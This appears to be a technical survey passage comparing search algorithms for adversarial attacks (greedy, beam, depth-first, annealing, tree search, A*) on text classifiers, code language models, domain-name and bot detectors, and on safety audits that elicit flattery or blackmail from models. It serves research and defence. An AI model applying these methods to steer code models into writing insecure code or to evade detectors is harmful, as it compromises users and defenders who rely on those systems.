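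The tool returns the program that makes the fewest errors on the examples, choosing the simpler program in a tie. Si and Zhang define the margin as the number of examples on which the intended program and a rival disagree. With a margin of 2, the rival starts with two errors and the intended program with none. If the attacker changes one of the two outputs to match the rival, each program has one error, and in these tasks the tool still returned the intended program. After the second change, the rival has no errors and the tool returns the rival. The search scores each set of examples by how badly the returned program does on other inputs. Because the first change doesn't alter the returned program, it scores no better than a useless change.

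The study compared three searches on generated tasks with known margins. The exact search tried every combination in a limited list of candidate changes:

| Margin | Changes allowed | Tasks | Candidates | Exact search | Greedy search | Beam, width 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 153 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
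| 3 | 2 | 30 | 210 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With two changes allowed, greedy search failed on all 60 tasks and the other two searches succeeded on all of them. The lack of even one chance success for greedy search suggests that the program always broke ties in the same order, or stopped when no single change helped.

The beam search result is less impressive than it looks because there were few candidates to search. The tasks with a margin of 2 had six examples, and the candidate counts are consistent with three possible replacements for each, which gives 18 single changes and 135 pairs, or 153 candidates in all. Seven examples give 21 single changes and 189 pairs, or 210. If the beam search used the same candidates, its first round had at most 21, so a beam of width 32 kept them all and couldn't miss anything the exact search found. The experiment is good evidence against relying on greedy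 search, but it doesn't show how much narrower than an exhaustive search a beam could be on these tasks.

Whether a search is exact also depends on its list of candidates. On 79 public tasks with three examples each, a single change succeeded on only one task, and the search found it with 100 candidate outputs per example but missed it with 20. When the attacker could make two or three changes on public tasks, the lists had two outputs per example. Two changes then succeeded on all 79 tasks with three examples and on none of 66 tasks with five. The successes are conclusive because the attacks worked, but the failures only rule out attacks that use those two outputs.

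### Keeping the previous beam

Beam search came into attacks on text partly because changes can depend on one another. In HotFlip, the 2017 method that estimates the effect of character edits from gradients, Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to find edits that work well together. Each path's score is the sum of its estimated gains. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th edit on a path and $x_{i-1}$ is the text just before it, a path of $r$ edits scores

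$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\partial L(x_{i-1})}{\partial c_i} ,$$

with $L$ standing for the loss. The search computes new slopes after every edit, so it notices when one edit has changed the value of the next. But a bad estimate for the first edit stays in the sum for the rest of the path. The attack changed an average of 4.2% of the characters to get a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that greedy search was less effective, especially when they required the model to be highly confident in the wrong label.

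Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, pointed out that if ordinary beam search keeps bad nodes at the start, the rest of the search suffers. This is a particular problem in the version they use for short texts. Each round takes one word and replaces it, in every text in the beam, with each of its synonyms. As the paper describes it, the search then keeps only texts in which the word was replaced, so the word has to change even if all its synonyms make the attack harder.

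To remedy this, they keep the previous beam alongside the best new candidates, so the next round can continue from a text in which the word is unchanged. On film and Yelp reviews, this version with a width of 1 fooled the language model BERT more often than ordinary beam search with a width of 6.

But "width" means different things in the two searches. According to the paper's formula, the improved search adds $K$ new texts in each round and never removes old ones, so it expands 1 text in the first round, $1 + K$ in the second and $1 + 2K$ in the third. With $K = 1$, it expands 55 texts over ten rounds. Ordinary beam search with a width of 6 also expands 55, one in the first round and six in each of the other nine. In a longer search, the improved version expands more. The film reviews average only 17 words, so the comparison may be roughly fair there. However, Zhao and colleagues give success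 rates without query counts, and some of the gain probably comes from a larger search.

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) avoids this growth by making old and new texts compete for the same $K$ places. The best score in the beam can then never get worse, and with $K = 1$ the search skips a word if none of its substitutes helps. The original text can still drop out once $K$ better-scoring texts have appeared, so the search recovers less easily from poor substitutions than the 2021 version does. Against BERT on film reviews, BeamAttack's success rate rose from 89.0% with a width of 1 to 92.6% with a width of 10, but the wider search needed about five times as many queries. Every version in the test kept the previous beam, so this difference measures the benefit of width. The paper doesn't compare the search with and without that feature.

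Both variants depend on taking the words one at a time, so that when an old text is expanded again, the search changes a different word. In a graph where the same edits are available in every round, such as the one for domain names, expanding an old node again would produce the same neighbours, so the search would have to keep the neighbours it hadn't expanded yet.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, make a related criticism of beam-search attacks on text. These attacks often filter substitutes once, by how similar they are in meaning to the original, and may discard candidates needed at a later step, a problem the paper calls "early-commitment bias". Its alternative measures similarity again at several points while building the text and chooses more cautious or bolder substitutes accordingly. This corrects the candidate list during the search, but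 the method still builds a single text and can't go back to an earlier one. The paper compares this approach with always choosing the middle candidate in the list, a weak baseline that gives little evidence of how the method would compare with a wider beam.

### When greedy search is nearly optimal

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked when greedy search has a guarantee. They describe a targeted attack as a choice of positions to change. Let $v(S)$ be the highest output for the target label that the attacker can get by changing only words in the set $S$. With at most $m$ changes, the task is

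$$\max_{|S| \le m} v(S) .$$

In general this problem is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a simple convex form, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Adding positions to $S$ can never lower $v$, because the attacker may leave the new positions alone. The guarantee also needs $v$ to be submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. If $X$ is contained in $Y$ and $i$ is a position outside both, then

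$$v(X \cup \{i\}) - v(X) \;\ge\; v(Y \cup \{i\}) - v(Y) .$$

In words, changing a word gains at least as much early on as it would after further changes.

The guarantee follows from a short standard argument. Suppose the greedy search has chosen some positions and is still a distance $g$ below the best possible value. Adding all $m$ positions of the best set would close that gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of those positions must close $g/m$ or more by itself, and greedy search picks a position at least as good. Each round therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap, and $m$ rounds leave at most

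$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m \le \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37 .$$

Greedy search thus achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the largest possible increase. The guarantee is better for small numbers of changes, at 75% for two and 70% for three.

A plateau violates the assumption. In the "box" example, replacing the "j" gains nothing at first but a great deal after the "f" has changed, so the returns increase. The theorem excludes cases like this, so the failures in Si and Zhang's experiment don't contradict it.

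Even where the guarantee holds, the attack can fail. Suppose the output for the target label starts at 0.10, three changes could raise it to 0.65, and the label flips at 0.50. Seventy percent of the possible increase brings the output only to about 0.49. The definition of $v(S)$ also assumes the best combination of replacements for all the positions in $S$, whereas an ordinary greedy search fixes each replacement as it goes and may end up with a worse combination.

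Lei and colleagues proved that $v$ is submodular for two kinds of neural network, under restrictive conditions:

- The first is a simplified convolutional network, which scans the text in windows of a few words. The windows must not overlap, and the final layer may have no negative weights. The network has no softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. The attacker may use only replacements that don't lower the response of any of the network's filters.
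- The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory must be a single number, two of the weights must be positive, and the activation function must never decrease and must be concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

The last condition excludes the most common activation functions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope that rises from 0 to 1, so it isn't concave. The sigmoid and tanh functions are concave only for positive inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover the recurrent classifier in the paper's experiments, because it had 512 hidden units. The proofs make it plausible that greedy search often works well on text, but they don't guarantee this for any model used in practice.

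The experiments suggest that an attack can get past small plateaus by changing several words per round instead of one. The team's method uses gradients to select up to five words and then tries combinations of replacements for all of them, so it can find pairs of changes that help only together. When the attacks could replace 20% of the words, this method fooled a convolutional classifier of news articles 45% of the time, compared with 28% for greedy search, and took about a fifth as long. On spam emails, the success rates were 45% and 25%.

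Part of the advantage came from randomness in the classifier, which randomly switched off 5% of its units while making predictions, so its output varied slightly from one query to the next. Lei and colleagues suggest that the gain from changing a single word was often too small to distinguish from this noise, while changing five words at once made a clearer difference. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. With 15 possible replacements for each of five words, plus the option of leaving each word unchanged, there are $16^5$ combinations per round, more than a million, so the paper's filters for meaning and grammar presumably removed most of them before the search began.

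## Depth-first search, backtracking and random walks

Beam search can't go back to a node it has discarded. Depth-first search can, because it follows one path to the limit, then backs up and tries the edges it passed over. With a path-length limit of $d$, it works like this:

1. Start at the original input.
2. Take the next untried edge from the current input and test the input it leads to.
3. If that input passes the goal test, return the path and stop.
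4. If the path has fewer than $d$ edges, continue from the new input. Otherwise, go back one step.
5. When an input has no untried edges left, go back one step. If this happens at the original input, no adversarial example exists within $d$ changes.

Suppose a graph of domain names has just four edges, which the search tries in this order:

| From | Edges lead to |
|---|---|
| lfjx | lejx, lajx |
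| lejx | lajx |
| lajx | ajx |

The toy detector is 60% confident that an algorithm generated lejx, equally confident about lajx, and 40% confident about ajx, the only adversarial example. With a limit of three changes, the search returns the path from lfjx to lejx to lajx to ajx. Going directly from lfjx to lajx and then to ajx would have taken only two changes, but depth-first search stops at the first adversarial example it finds, however long the path.

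### Time and memory

If every node has $b$ edges, depth-first search may have to test $b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$ inputs. Breadth-first search, which tests everything one change away, then everything two changes away, and so on, has the same worst case. The difference is in memory. Breadth-first search has to store a whole layer of inputs to build the next one, while depth-first search needs only the current path. For three edits to lfjx, without removing duplicates:

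| Search | Names tested, at most | Names stored, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 47.8 million | 4 |
| Breadth-first | 47.8 million | 117,648 |
| Beam, width 3 | 2,916 | 3 between rounds |

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* makes breadth-first search feasible by following only the $k$ most promising new variable names from each program. The number of programs tested still grows exponentially with the number of steps. With $k = 5$ and three steps, the search tests up to 155 programs, whereas a beam search of width 5 choosing from the same candidates would test 55.

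For an attacker with a limited number of queries, the order of testing matters more than memory. Depth-first search tries all the alternatives for its later edits before it changes the first one. Suppose the search starts by inserting a character into lfjx and that insertion is useless. It then tests up to 172,404 longer sequences before it tries a different first edit, so with 1,000 queries it never does. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the same weakness in the search for mathematical proofs, where a deep branch of valid but useless steps can use up the whole search budget.

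If a depth-first search scores all the neighbours of a node and tries the best first, its first descent is the same as greedy search, and it backtracks only if that descent fails. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025) similarly combines backtracking with a learned ranking. The paper says that its search reaches the optimal solution by discarding worse ones, but it also describes the search as stopping at the first success. Such a search is sure to find the lowest-cost solution only if it tries candidates in order of cost.

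### Cycles and endless paths

Without a path-length limit, depth-first search may never finish. An attacker who can replace any letter can turn lfjx into lajx and back again forever. Cycle pruning, which drops a path that returns to an earlier input, prevents this but doesn't help in an infinite graph, such as the web-traffic graph, where each edge adds a dummy packet and so leads to a new record. There the search can keep adding packets without ever backtracking, even if a different first packet would have worked at once. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives both infinite graphs and graphs with cycles as reasons why depth-first search may not halt.

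The limit has to be large enough to include a solution, but a large limit allows needlessly long paths. Iterative deepening avoids having to guess the limit. It runs depth-first search with a limit of one change, then starts again with two, then three, until it finds an adversarial example or reaches the largest limit allowed. On the four-name graph, the first round tests lejx and lajx and finds no adversarial example. The second round tests lejx, lajx at the end of the longer path, lajx again directly, and then ajx, and returns the path with two changes. The result has the fewest possible changes because every shorter path has already been tested.

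Iterative deepening repeats its early rounds, but most of the work is in the last one. For lfjx, three rounds test at most 47,963,052 names, 0.25% more than a single search with a limit of three. In general the work increases by a factor of about $b/(b-1)$, so it roughly doubles when each node has two edges. Iterative deepening also makes better use of a small query budget. With 1,000 queries, it tests all 324 single edits to lfjx before it moves on to pairs, whereas plain depth-first search with a limit of three may use them all on sequences that start with the same edit.

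If edges have different costs, the path with the fewest changes may not have the lowest cost. Depth-first branch and bound, described in *More Sophisticated Search*, a chapter section of the same textbook, searches for the lowest-cost path. It continues after its first success and drops any path that already costs as much as the best solution so far. On the four-name graph with equal costs, it would find the three-change path, then replace it with the two-change one. It must finish the search to prove that its final answer has the lowest cost.

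### How a visited list can lose a solution

Keeping a list of tested inputs and skipping them saves queries, but in a depth-limited search it can cause a false failure. Take the four-name graph with a limit of two changes:

| Step | Path | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lfjx → lejx | tests lejx and adds it to the list |
| 2 | lfjx → lejx → lajx | tests lajx, adds it to the list and backs up at the limit |
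| 3 | lfjx → lajx | skips lajx because it is on the list |
| 4 | lfjx | has no edges left and reports failure |

The search never tests ajx, although it is two changes from lfjx. When the search first reaches lajx, it has no changes left, so it tests lajx but nothing beyond it. The second path reaches lajx with one change left, which would have been enough to reach ajx.

Under a length limit, the search has to store the number of changes along with each input, and skip a repeated input only if the new path to it is no shorter. The model's output for lajx hasn't changed, so the search can reuse it and query the model only on ajx. Cycle pruning is still safe, since removing the loop gives a shorter path to the same input.

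Iterative deepening doesn't correct the error. Even if it clears the list between rounds, the faulty search fails with a limit of two and succeeds with a limit of three, so it returns the longer path. A tester would wrongly conclude that the model withstands every pair of changes.

### Random walks and simulated annealing

Greedy search is depth-first search that stops after one descent. A random walk doesn't backtrack either, and it doesn't use scores. It picks an edge at random, moves to the next input and repeats, usually starting over after a fixed number of steps.

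A random walk can be a reasonable choice when the score gives no guidance. In the "box" example, the detector's confidence falls only if the name contains "box", and the shortest solutions take two edits. A random walk of two edits from lfjx has about a 1 in 14,400 chance of finding one, so repeated walks need about 29,000 queries on average. Depth-first search with a depth limit of two and randomly ordered edits needs about 17,000 on average and at most 117,972. Random walks have no such maximum because they may repeat sequences that have already failed.

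Simulated annealing uses the score but sometimes accepts a worse input. In its standard form, it always accepts an improvement and accepts a drop of $\Delta$ in the score with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T} ,$$

where $T$, the temperature, falls as the search goes on. Suppose the current name is lajx, with a loss of 0.51, and the search proposes fjx, with a loss of 0.22. It accepts with a probability of 56% at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.05. It therefore wanders at first and ends up behaving much like greedy search.

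Eykholt and colleagues built two search methods into URET, annealing and beam search. Annealing proposes a random number of edits at once and scores only the result, so it can jump from lfjx to lbox even if the strings in between don't score better. However, it has to find the right combination by chance, which may be why it did worse than beam search with exact scoring in the domain-name test.

### Monte Carlo tree search

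Monte Carlo tree search also uses randomness, but keeps statistics about the branches it has tried. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Selection: follow the tree from its root to a leaf, choosing a child at every node.
2. Expansion: add the leaf's children to the tree.
3. Simulation: make random changes from a new child until the path ends, and compute a reward.
4. Backpropagation: add the reward to the total of every node on the way back to the root.

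The usual rule for choosing a child is to maximise

$$\frac{r}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}} ,$$

where $r$ is the child's total reward, $n$ the number of visits to it and $N$ the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours children that have done well and the second those with few visits. The constant $c$ sets the balance.

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to images. They described each change as a move by two players, where one picks a visually prominent part of the image and the other picks a pixel there and sets it to its highest or lowest value. In the experiments the players cooperated. A path ends when the model gives the wrong label or the image exceeds a norm limit. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original, so smaller changes get a higher reward. After a set time, the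 child with the best average reward becomes the new root.

The paper proves that the method finds the closest adversarial example on a grid of possible images once it has explored the whole tree. Exploring the whole tree is impossible in practice. The paper estimates that there are roughly $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ states even for small images. That estimate counts different orders of the same changes as different states, but even ignoring order, there are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 of 1,000 pixel values. The program therefore stops after a fixed number of iterations without improvement, such as 10 or 20, so it isn't guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example.

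With a minute per image, the tree search changed an average of 14.1 pixel values on MNIST digits. An attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses gradients changed 8.5, and two versions of JSMA, a greedy gradient attack, changed 17 and 20. The tree search had no access to the model's parameters. Wicker and colleagues took the other attacks' results from an earlier paper, so the comparison is indirect. The comparison on colour images is unclear because Carlini and Wagner's figure of 5.8 is in pixels, while the tree search's figure of 9 is in colour values, and each pixel has three colour values.

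A later paper, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), stores the best image found so far at each node of the tree. The distance from the original image to the one stored at the root is an upper bound on the model's safe radius, the distance within which no adversarial example exists. More searching can lower this bound but can't show that the safe radius is that large.

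*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) uses tree search to change programs so that a classifier names the wrong author. Unlike greedy search, it looks several changes ahead before each move. It then moves to the child with the best average score and builds a new tree from there. But a branch can have a low average even when one rare continuation succeeds, because the rest do nothing, as happens with "box".

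### Greedy Cayley Graph Search

*XOXO* tests whether changing names in code that a language model reads, without affecting what the code does, makes the model write faulty code. Its Greedy Cayley Graph Search first samples single changes and records the model's confidence after each. If none succeeds, it combines them one after another, starting with the change that left the lowest confidence and testing each combination as it goes. If this also fails, it samples more changes and starts again from the original code, until it runs out of queries.

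The search thus makes a series of deep descents with restarts, without backtracking within a descent. The paper says that inverse changes let the search undo earlier steps, but the implementation skips any change involving a name it has already used, which seems to rule this out.

The search also never re-scores the remaining changes during a descent. With 50 compatible changes, it uses 50 queries to score them and at most 50 to combine them, whereas greedy search with re-scoring could use 1,275. The reduction in queries depends on whether changes that work well alone also work well together.

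For generated code, the confidence is the average log-probability of the words and symbols the model produced:

$$\alpha(c) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n} ,$$

where $c$ is the input code, $n$ is the number of words and symbols in the output, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th of them. The paper's premise, which it calls monotonicity, is that if changes $g_i$ and $g_j$ each lower this confidence, applying both lowers it at least as far as the better of the two:

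$$\alpha(g_i g_j(c)) \le \min\big(\alpha(g_i(c)), \alpha(g_j(c))\big) .$$

The team sampled pairs of such changes and ran a one-tailed t-test, which gave p-values below $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$ on two datasets. This is strong evidence that the inequality holds on average, but not that it holds for every pair. Suppose the second change lowers confidence by a further 0.10 in 60% of pairs and raises it by 0.05 in the other 40%. The average is a drop of 0.04, and 200 pairs would be enough for a p-value below the paper's, even though the inequality fails for 40% of pairs. The test also covers only pairs, while a descent may combine many changes and, after using up those that lowered confidence, goes on to those that raised it.

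The paper compares the full search with its first phase alone, which tries only single changes and which the paper calls unguided. The success rate is the share of initially correct programs that the attack turned into programs failing at least one test. These are averages over five runs on two sets of Python problems:

| Model | HumanEval+, single changes | HumanEval+, full search | MBPP+, single changes | MBPP+, full search |
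|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 74.2% | 78.7% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 88.4% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 76.9% | 85.7% | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 70.8% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 43.5% | 50.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |

Combining changes added about five percentage points on HumanEval+ and one on MBPP+, and it saved a few queries in most cases. The gain was consistent but small, because single changes were usually enough. Even with the full search, successful attacks on Codestral changed only 2.0 names on average on HumanEval+ and 1.2 on MBPP+. These models seem to be so fragile that searching deeper adds little.

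In a third test, success meant producing a program that worked but failed a security test. The full search did better on five of the six models and worse on DeepSeek Coder 33B, 64% against 67%. These differences mean little because each model had only about 9 to 13 correct programs to attack, judging by starting scores that fit a set of 25 tasks. The paper's headline average of 73% combines all three tests, despite their different definitions of success. It also includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team could attack only with single changes because its interface doesn't return the probabilities that the full search needs.

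The method succeeded more often than earlier attacks on classifiers of code. On three models that detect security defects, it succeeded in 93 to 98% of cases, compared with 74 to 87% for RNNS, the best of the four earlier attacks, and it used fewer queries. However, these models were only about 62% accurate, so their decisions may have been easy to change. On models that detect duplicated code, which were 85 to 97% accurate, it succeeded in 64 to 72% of cases, compared with 43 to 47% for RNNS. The paper doesn't report results for single changes on these tasks, so we can't tell how much combining changes helped.

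### Depth-first audits against beam search

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) compared depth-first and beam search in safety audits of language models. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, has one model play the user in a conversation with the model under test, to check for unwanted behaviour such as flattery or blackmail. A judge model scores the replies. Each node is the conversation so far, and each edge adds a message and its reply. The same message can lead to different nodes because the reply is partly random, whereas a character edit always produces the same text.

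Petri's auditor continues one conversation and rolls back to an earlier point when the current line doesn't seem to be working. This resembles depth-first search, except that the auditor decides when to backtrack and doesn't try every edge. The alternative is a beam search over four conversations. On each of up to 12 turns, the auditor proposes two messages per conversation, and the search keeps four of the eight results.

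The study tried several ways to choose those four. One was to choose at random. Another was to ask a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, how strongly the behaviour was likely to appear in later turns. The others used a value probe, a linear function of the tested model's internal activations, trained to predict judge scores with later scores counting for less. Along a single conversation, the training target is

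$$V_t = r_t + 0.9\,V_{t+1} ,$$

where $r_t$ is the judge's score at turn $t$. A turn can therefore get credit for leading to the behaviour before any appears. Where a conversation branches, the "expected" probe uses the average value of the branches and the "max" probe uses the highest.

Each audit's result is the highest judge score of any reply, from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over 18 behaviours, with 10 audits of each, for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model:

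| Search | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam, expected probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam, max probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam, Opus judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The random beam beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on the other two, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Choosing with a probe instead of at random added another 0.06 to 0.10. Search structure accounts for roughly two-thirds or more of the total gain, and the probe's ranking accounts for the rest. The auditor still writes every message in the random beam, so the beam doesn't search all conversations at random.

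The judge did about as well as the probes but needed 288 extra model calls per audit. The probes need access to the model's activations, so outsiders who can only query the model can't use them. The probes transfer between models. Those trained on conversations with the 4B model scored 0.79 on the newer Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.68 for random choice.

The scoring method may favour the beam, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, and audits that use equal numbers of tokens don't necessarily produce equal numbers of replies. The auditor also no longer decided when to roll back once the beam was used, so the gain over Petri may partly reflect poor rollback decisions. None of the tests used depth-first search with a probe choosing when and where to back up. The results are good evidence against leaving rollback decisions to the auditor, but they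 don't show that a beam would beat a well-guided depth-first search.

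## Best-first search and A*, and their guarantees

Depth-first search backs up to the most recent input with untried edges, even if another input on the frontier looks much better. Best-first search always continues from the best-scoring input on the frontier. With the right kind of score, the first adversarial example it returns has the lowest cost of any in the graph.

### One algorithm, four scores

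Kulynych and colleagues use a general form of best-first search called BF*. Low scores are better here, because the score stands for a cost:

1. Put the original input on the frontier.
2. Remove the input with the lowest score from the frontier.
3. If it passes the goal test, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, score its neighbours and add them to the frontier.
5. If the search has reached a neighbour before, keep the lower of the two scores. If that neighbour has already been expanded and its score has now fallen, put it back on the frontier.
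6. Go back to step 2, unless the frontier is empty.

Let $g(v)$ be the total cost of the cheapest path found so far from the original input to $v$. A heuristic, $h(v)$, is an estimate of the cost still to come. Four standard algorithms differ only in how they combine the two:

| Algorithm | Score | Expands next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | $g(v)$ | the input with the lowest cost so far |
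| Greedy best-first search | $h(v)$ | the input that seems closest to the goal |
| A* | $g(v) + h(v)$ | the input with the lowest estimated total cost |
| Weighted A* | $g(v) + \lambda h(v)$, with $\lambda > 1$ | as A*, but favouring inputs that seem close to the goal |

The paper's table uses the cost of the last edge in place of $g(v)$, which would give a different algorithm. Suppose an attacker can succeed with either three \$1 changes or a single \$2 change. A search that compares only the latest edges follows the \$1 edges first and returns the \$3 solution, whereas one that compares accumulated costs returns the \$2 solution.

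The search also has to test inputs when it removes them from the frontier, as in step 3, not when it generates them. Suppose one direct change costs \$5 and a pair of \$1 changes also works. The first expansion puts the \$5 solution on the frontier, but the search removes it only when nothing with a lower score remains, and by then it has found the \$2 solution.

### A lower bound from continuous space

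A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Kulynych and colleagues get one by ignoring, for the estimate only, the rule that inputs must be real. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point that passes the goal test, whether or not any real object has that feature vector. If each edge costs the distance it covers, then for any adversarial example $x^*$ and the cheapest path to it through $v_1, \dots, v_{n-1}$,

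$$r(x) \;\le\; \|x - x^*\| \;\le\; \|x - v_1\| + \|v_1 - v_2\| + \dots + \|v_{n-1} - x^*\| \;=\; C_G(x, x^*) .$$

The first inequality holds because $x^*$ passes the test, so the nearest point that passes can't be further away. The second is the triangle inequality. The heuristic is therefore $r(x)$, or 0 if $x$ already passes. Any lower bound on $r(x)$ is admissible too.

For a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the distance has a simple formula. A change $\Delta$ that reaches the boundary $f = 0$ must satisfy $w \cdot \Delta = -f(x)$. By Hölder's inequality, $|w \cdot \Delta| \le \|w\|_* \, \|\Delta\|$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. So

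$$\|\Delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_*} ,$$

and some change achieves equality. The dual of the $L_1$ norm is the max norm, the dual of the max norm is the $L_1$ norm, and the $L_2$ norm is its own dual. The $L_1$ case is easy to see directly, because the most effective way to spend one unit of $L_1$ change is to put it all into the feature with the largest weight.

This formula gives the distance to the 50% boundary. If an attacker needs the detector to be 75% confident that an account is human, $f$ must fall to $-1.10$, and the numerator becomes $f(x) + 1.10$. The paper gives only the 50% formula, which overestimates the distance to the 75% boundary for inputs just short of it. This would rarely matter in the Twitter graph, because any account that hasn't reached the goal is at least one edge away from it, at a cost of 2. The 50% formula could therefore break the guarantee only if the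 largest weight were below 0.55.

### Why A* returns the cheapest solution

Suppose the cheapest adversarial example costs $C^*$ and A* is about to return one that costs more, $C$. Its heuristic is 0, so its score is $C$. Follow the cheapest path from the original input until the first input that the search has not yet expanded at its lowest cost. That input, $v$, is on the frontier, and because $h$ is admissible,

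$$g(v) + h(v) \;\le\; C^* \;<\; C .$$

But the search always removes the node with the lowest score first, so it would have removed $v$ before the costlier solution. This contradiction proves that A* returns a solution of cost $C^*$. Setting $h = 0$ everywhere gives the proof for uniform-cost search.

The same argument applies to weighted A*, where the score of $v$ is $g(v) + \lambda h(v)$. This score is at most $\lambda C^*$, so the search never returns a solution whose cost is more than $\lambda$ times the minimum.

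The proof relies on step 5, but A* never has to expand an input twice if the heuristic is consistent, meaning that $h(v) \le \omega(v, v') + h(v')$ for every edge. Kulynych and colleagues mention consistency as a condition for efficiency but don't say whether their heuristic is consistent. The exact distance $r$ is consistent by the triangle inequality, but a looser lower bound on $r$ might not be.

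The proof of admissibility needs norm-based edge costs at its last step, where it replaces the distances along the path with the path's cost. That step would still hold if every edge cost at least the distance it covers. If an edge moves the input by 3 but costs only 1, the heuristic may estimate a remaining cost of 3 when the true cost is 1, and A* may return a solution of cost 2 instead. Using $r(x)/s$ as the heuristic restores the guarantee if no edge covers more than $s$ units of distance per unit of cost, though a large $s$ makes the heuristic nearly useless. A weighted norm can also represent different costs for different features, but the Twitter bot experiments, which measured cost in dollars, used uniform-cost search.

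### A four-step example

Let $f = x_1 + 2x_2 - 7$, with the search starting at $(0, 0)$. Each edge raises or lowers one coordinate by 1 and costs 1, and the goal is $f > 0$. Three steps can raise $f$ by at most 6, to $-1$, so every solution needs at least four steps. The only four-step solution is $(0, 4)$.

Edge costs equal $L_1$ distances and the largest weight is 2, so the heuristic is $|f|/2$ until the goal:

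| Input | $f$ | Cost so far | Heuristic | A* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −7 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 1) | −5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 2) | −3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 3) | −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 4) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | −6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (−1, 0) | −8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (0, −1) | −9 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Uniform-cost search expands all 25 inputs within three steps of the start before it expands any that are four steps away. It may then expand up to 15 others before it removes the goal, $(0, 4)$. A* first expands the four inputs with a score of 3.5. The goal then ties with $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$ at a score of 4, so A* expands between four and eight inputs in total, depending on how it breaks ties.

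Doubling the heuristic removes most of the ties. The scores along the direct route become 7, 6, 5, 4 and 4, and only $(1, 3)$ ties with the goal, so weighted A* expands four or five inputs. Greedy best-first search has the same tie, because $(1, 3)$ lies exactly on the boundary and its heuristic is 0. If greedy search expands $(1, 3)$, it finds two five-step solutions whose heuristic is also 0, and may return one of those instead of $(0, 4)$.

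An admissible heuristic is useful even without a complete search. Its value at $(0, 0)$ is 3.5, which proves that every solution takes at least four whole steps. If a fast search without guarantees finds $(0, 4)$, this bound proves that the answer is optimal. More generally, the lowest score on A*'s frontier is always a lower bound on the minimum, even if the search runs out of time.

### The Twitter-bot experiment

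Kulynych and colleagues attacked a linear model (logistic regression) that distinguished bots from humans with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common class. They ran A* from each of the 41 test accounts that the model labelled as bots. The optimal evasion took 2.2 changes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Reaching 75% confidence that the account was human took 3.9 changes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7.

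In one example, the search removed an app from the list of apps an account used and moved the account's number of favourites up by one bucket. The model's confidence that the account was human rose from 12% to 54%.

The guarantee covers only the graph as defined, including the edges that change an account's list of apps but not its app count. Seven of the paper's ten example solutions change the number of apps on the list but not the count. Some of these accounts may therefore be impossible, unless the count's bucket is wide enough to cover both numbers. Edges that allow impossible changes can lower the minimum but not raise it, so the true averages may be higher than 2.2 and 3.9.

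A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search in the basic attack, and 2 to 31 times fewer when the attack required 75% confidence. A* didn't always finish sooner, which the paper attributes to its Python code. The high-confidence searches took up to 100 times as long as the basic ones.

Weighting the heuristic saved much more time, reducing the running time by three orders of magnitude with $\lambda = 5$. The team tried weights of 2, 3, 5 and 10, and every solution in the basic attack still had the minimum cost. A few high-confidence solutions had higher costs, at most 1.2 times the minimum.

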